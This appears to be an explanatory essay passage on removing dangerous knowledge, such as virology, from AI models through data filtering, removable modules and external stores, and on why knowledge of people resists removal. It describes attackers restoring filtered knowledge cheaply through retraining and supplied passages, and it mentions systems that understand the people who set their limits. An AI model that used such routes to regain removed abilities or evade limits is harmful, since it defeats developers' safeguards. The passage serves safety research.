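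O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless questions about related biology, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where the models couldn't compare answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects and on common sense didn't noticeably fall. The researchers caution that standard tests could miss other damage, and their models were weaker than the best of similar size.

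The filtered models still did well on the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering removed the facts but not the ability to understand them, so anyone who connects such a model to a search engine can supply the missing facts.

Throwing out whole documents also wastes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead, which reduced medical ability just as much while harming other abilities less. For their largest models, learning medicine then took 7,000 times as much computing power.

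Other methods let a model learn a subject but store that knowledge in a part developers can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a network a shared core and a small extra module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their main experiment, training on virology text always changed the virology module but changed the core only about half the time. Switching off the module then removed the subject about as well as never training on it, and the model lost little ability in other subjects. One training run could thus replace five runs on separately filtered data. The gap on removed subjects grew with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, as it did for the protein models.

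Modules also handled missing labels better than filtering did. When the researchers labeled only half the training text, filtering barely worked. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for the models that used modules. The researchers think a module that already specializes in virology absorbs much of what the network learns from unlabeled virology text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines a subject to removable parameters and also tolerates labeling errors.

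### Can the knowledge come back?

When developers try to remove knowledge from a model after training, a few hundred steps of further training on the subject usually restore it. Models trained on filtered data resist this retraining for much longer, and those that O'Brien and colleagues built resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. But no defense they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained a model and gave it the relevant passages.

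Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even a 10,000-step run costs only about $50, and restoring the lost skills to their own largest protein model took less than $80 of computing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder by alternating ordinary training with steps that made a model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to a $50 run, it would still cost only about $1,000.

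Finding the right text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that their biology dataset is part of a collection that, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous information to be harder to gather. The difficulty depends on the subject, though, since viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases and any novel can be used to teach a model about people.

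### Why people are harder to remove than viruses

Virology has its own vocabulary and makes up a small share of what people write. Suppose a billion documents include a million about hazardous biology, and a filter removes 99% of the documents it targets. It leaves 10,000 hazardous documents, or about one in 100,000. Now suppose 900 million of the documents reveal something about how people think. The same filter would discard almost 90% of the developers' text and still leave 9 million of these documents alongside the 100 million others, so about one remaining document in twelve would contain information about how people think.

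A real filter would do worse, because no list of terms could find those documents. "She waited until he had left before she opened the letter" contains no technical words, but a model could still learn something about secrets from it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Filtering out toxic writing, by contrast, hasn't reliably made models harder to misuse, and knowledge of people is at least as widely spread as toxic writing.

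Roland and colleagues add that if wanted and unwanted abilities overlap enough, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. A general assistant is an extreme case, since it has to work out what people mean by their requests.

Developers could avoid the problem by never using human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in computer-generated virtual worlds, where it would be much less likely to develop a model of humans. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way. This works only if developers can simulate what the system has to learn. They can simulate chess and much of physics, but a simulated shop needs simulated customers, and a system that learns to predict realistic customers also learns about people.

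### Keeping knowledge outside the model

Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* briefly mentions moving knowledge out of a model's parameters and into explicit stores that people can update. He expects this to make AI cheaper or better. It could also keep models narrow, though he doesn't present it that way. Developers could give a hospital's system a store of drug facts and a chemist's system a store of reactions, and control what went into each.

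O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for companies that keep their models on their own servers. The company would filter sensitive biology out of the model and put it in a database that the model could read only when working for trusted users. A filtered model can still use facts that it reads but never learned in training, which is a weakness if anyone can download the model but useful if the company controls what it reads.

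A store can't replace everything in the parameters, though. The model still has to understand language well enough to use the store, and a model that learns language from human writing also learns about people. Stores would therefore be more useful for keeping knowledge of viruses or chemistry out of the parameters than for keeping out knowledge of people.

### Limiting the task instead

In the same essay, Drexler relies mainly on the approach he defended in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which limits a system's task but leaves its knowledge broad. This keeps the benefits of a broad world model. For example, a shop's agent can understand its customers, and a system that designs transit can know that passengers' bones can break.

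But the limits then have to hold against a system that may understand the people who set them, whereas a system's ignorance offers some protection even after the limits fail. People can also remove limits more easily than they can restore knowledge. A new instruction or an extra tool can turn a translator into an agent within a minute, while restoring biology knowledge that was filtered out of the training data takes at least some money, data and skill. On the other hand, a company can check which tools a system has and how much money it may spend much more easily than it can establish what a large model has inferred from its training.

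Developers can remove some knowledge from a model and limit how it uses the rest, because removing a subject barely hurts performance when the task never rewards it. A shop's agent would earn just as much without knowing virology, but it would be nearly useless without any knowledge of people, so its owner has to rely on limits there. A protein model needs no knowledge of people. Medicine is harder to handle because it includes designing molecules as well as planning trials, which does require knowledge of people.
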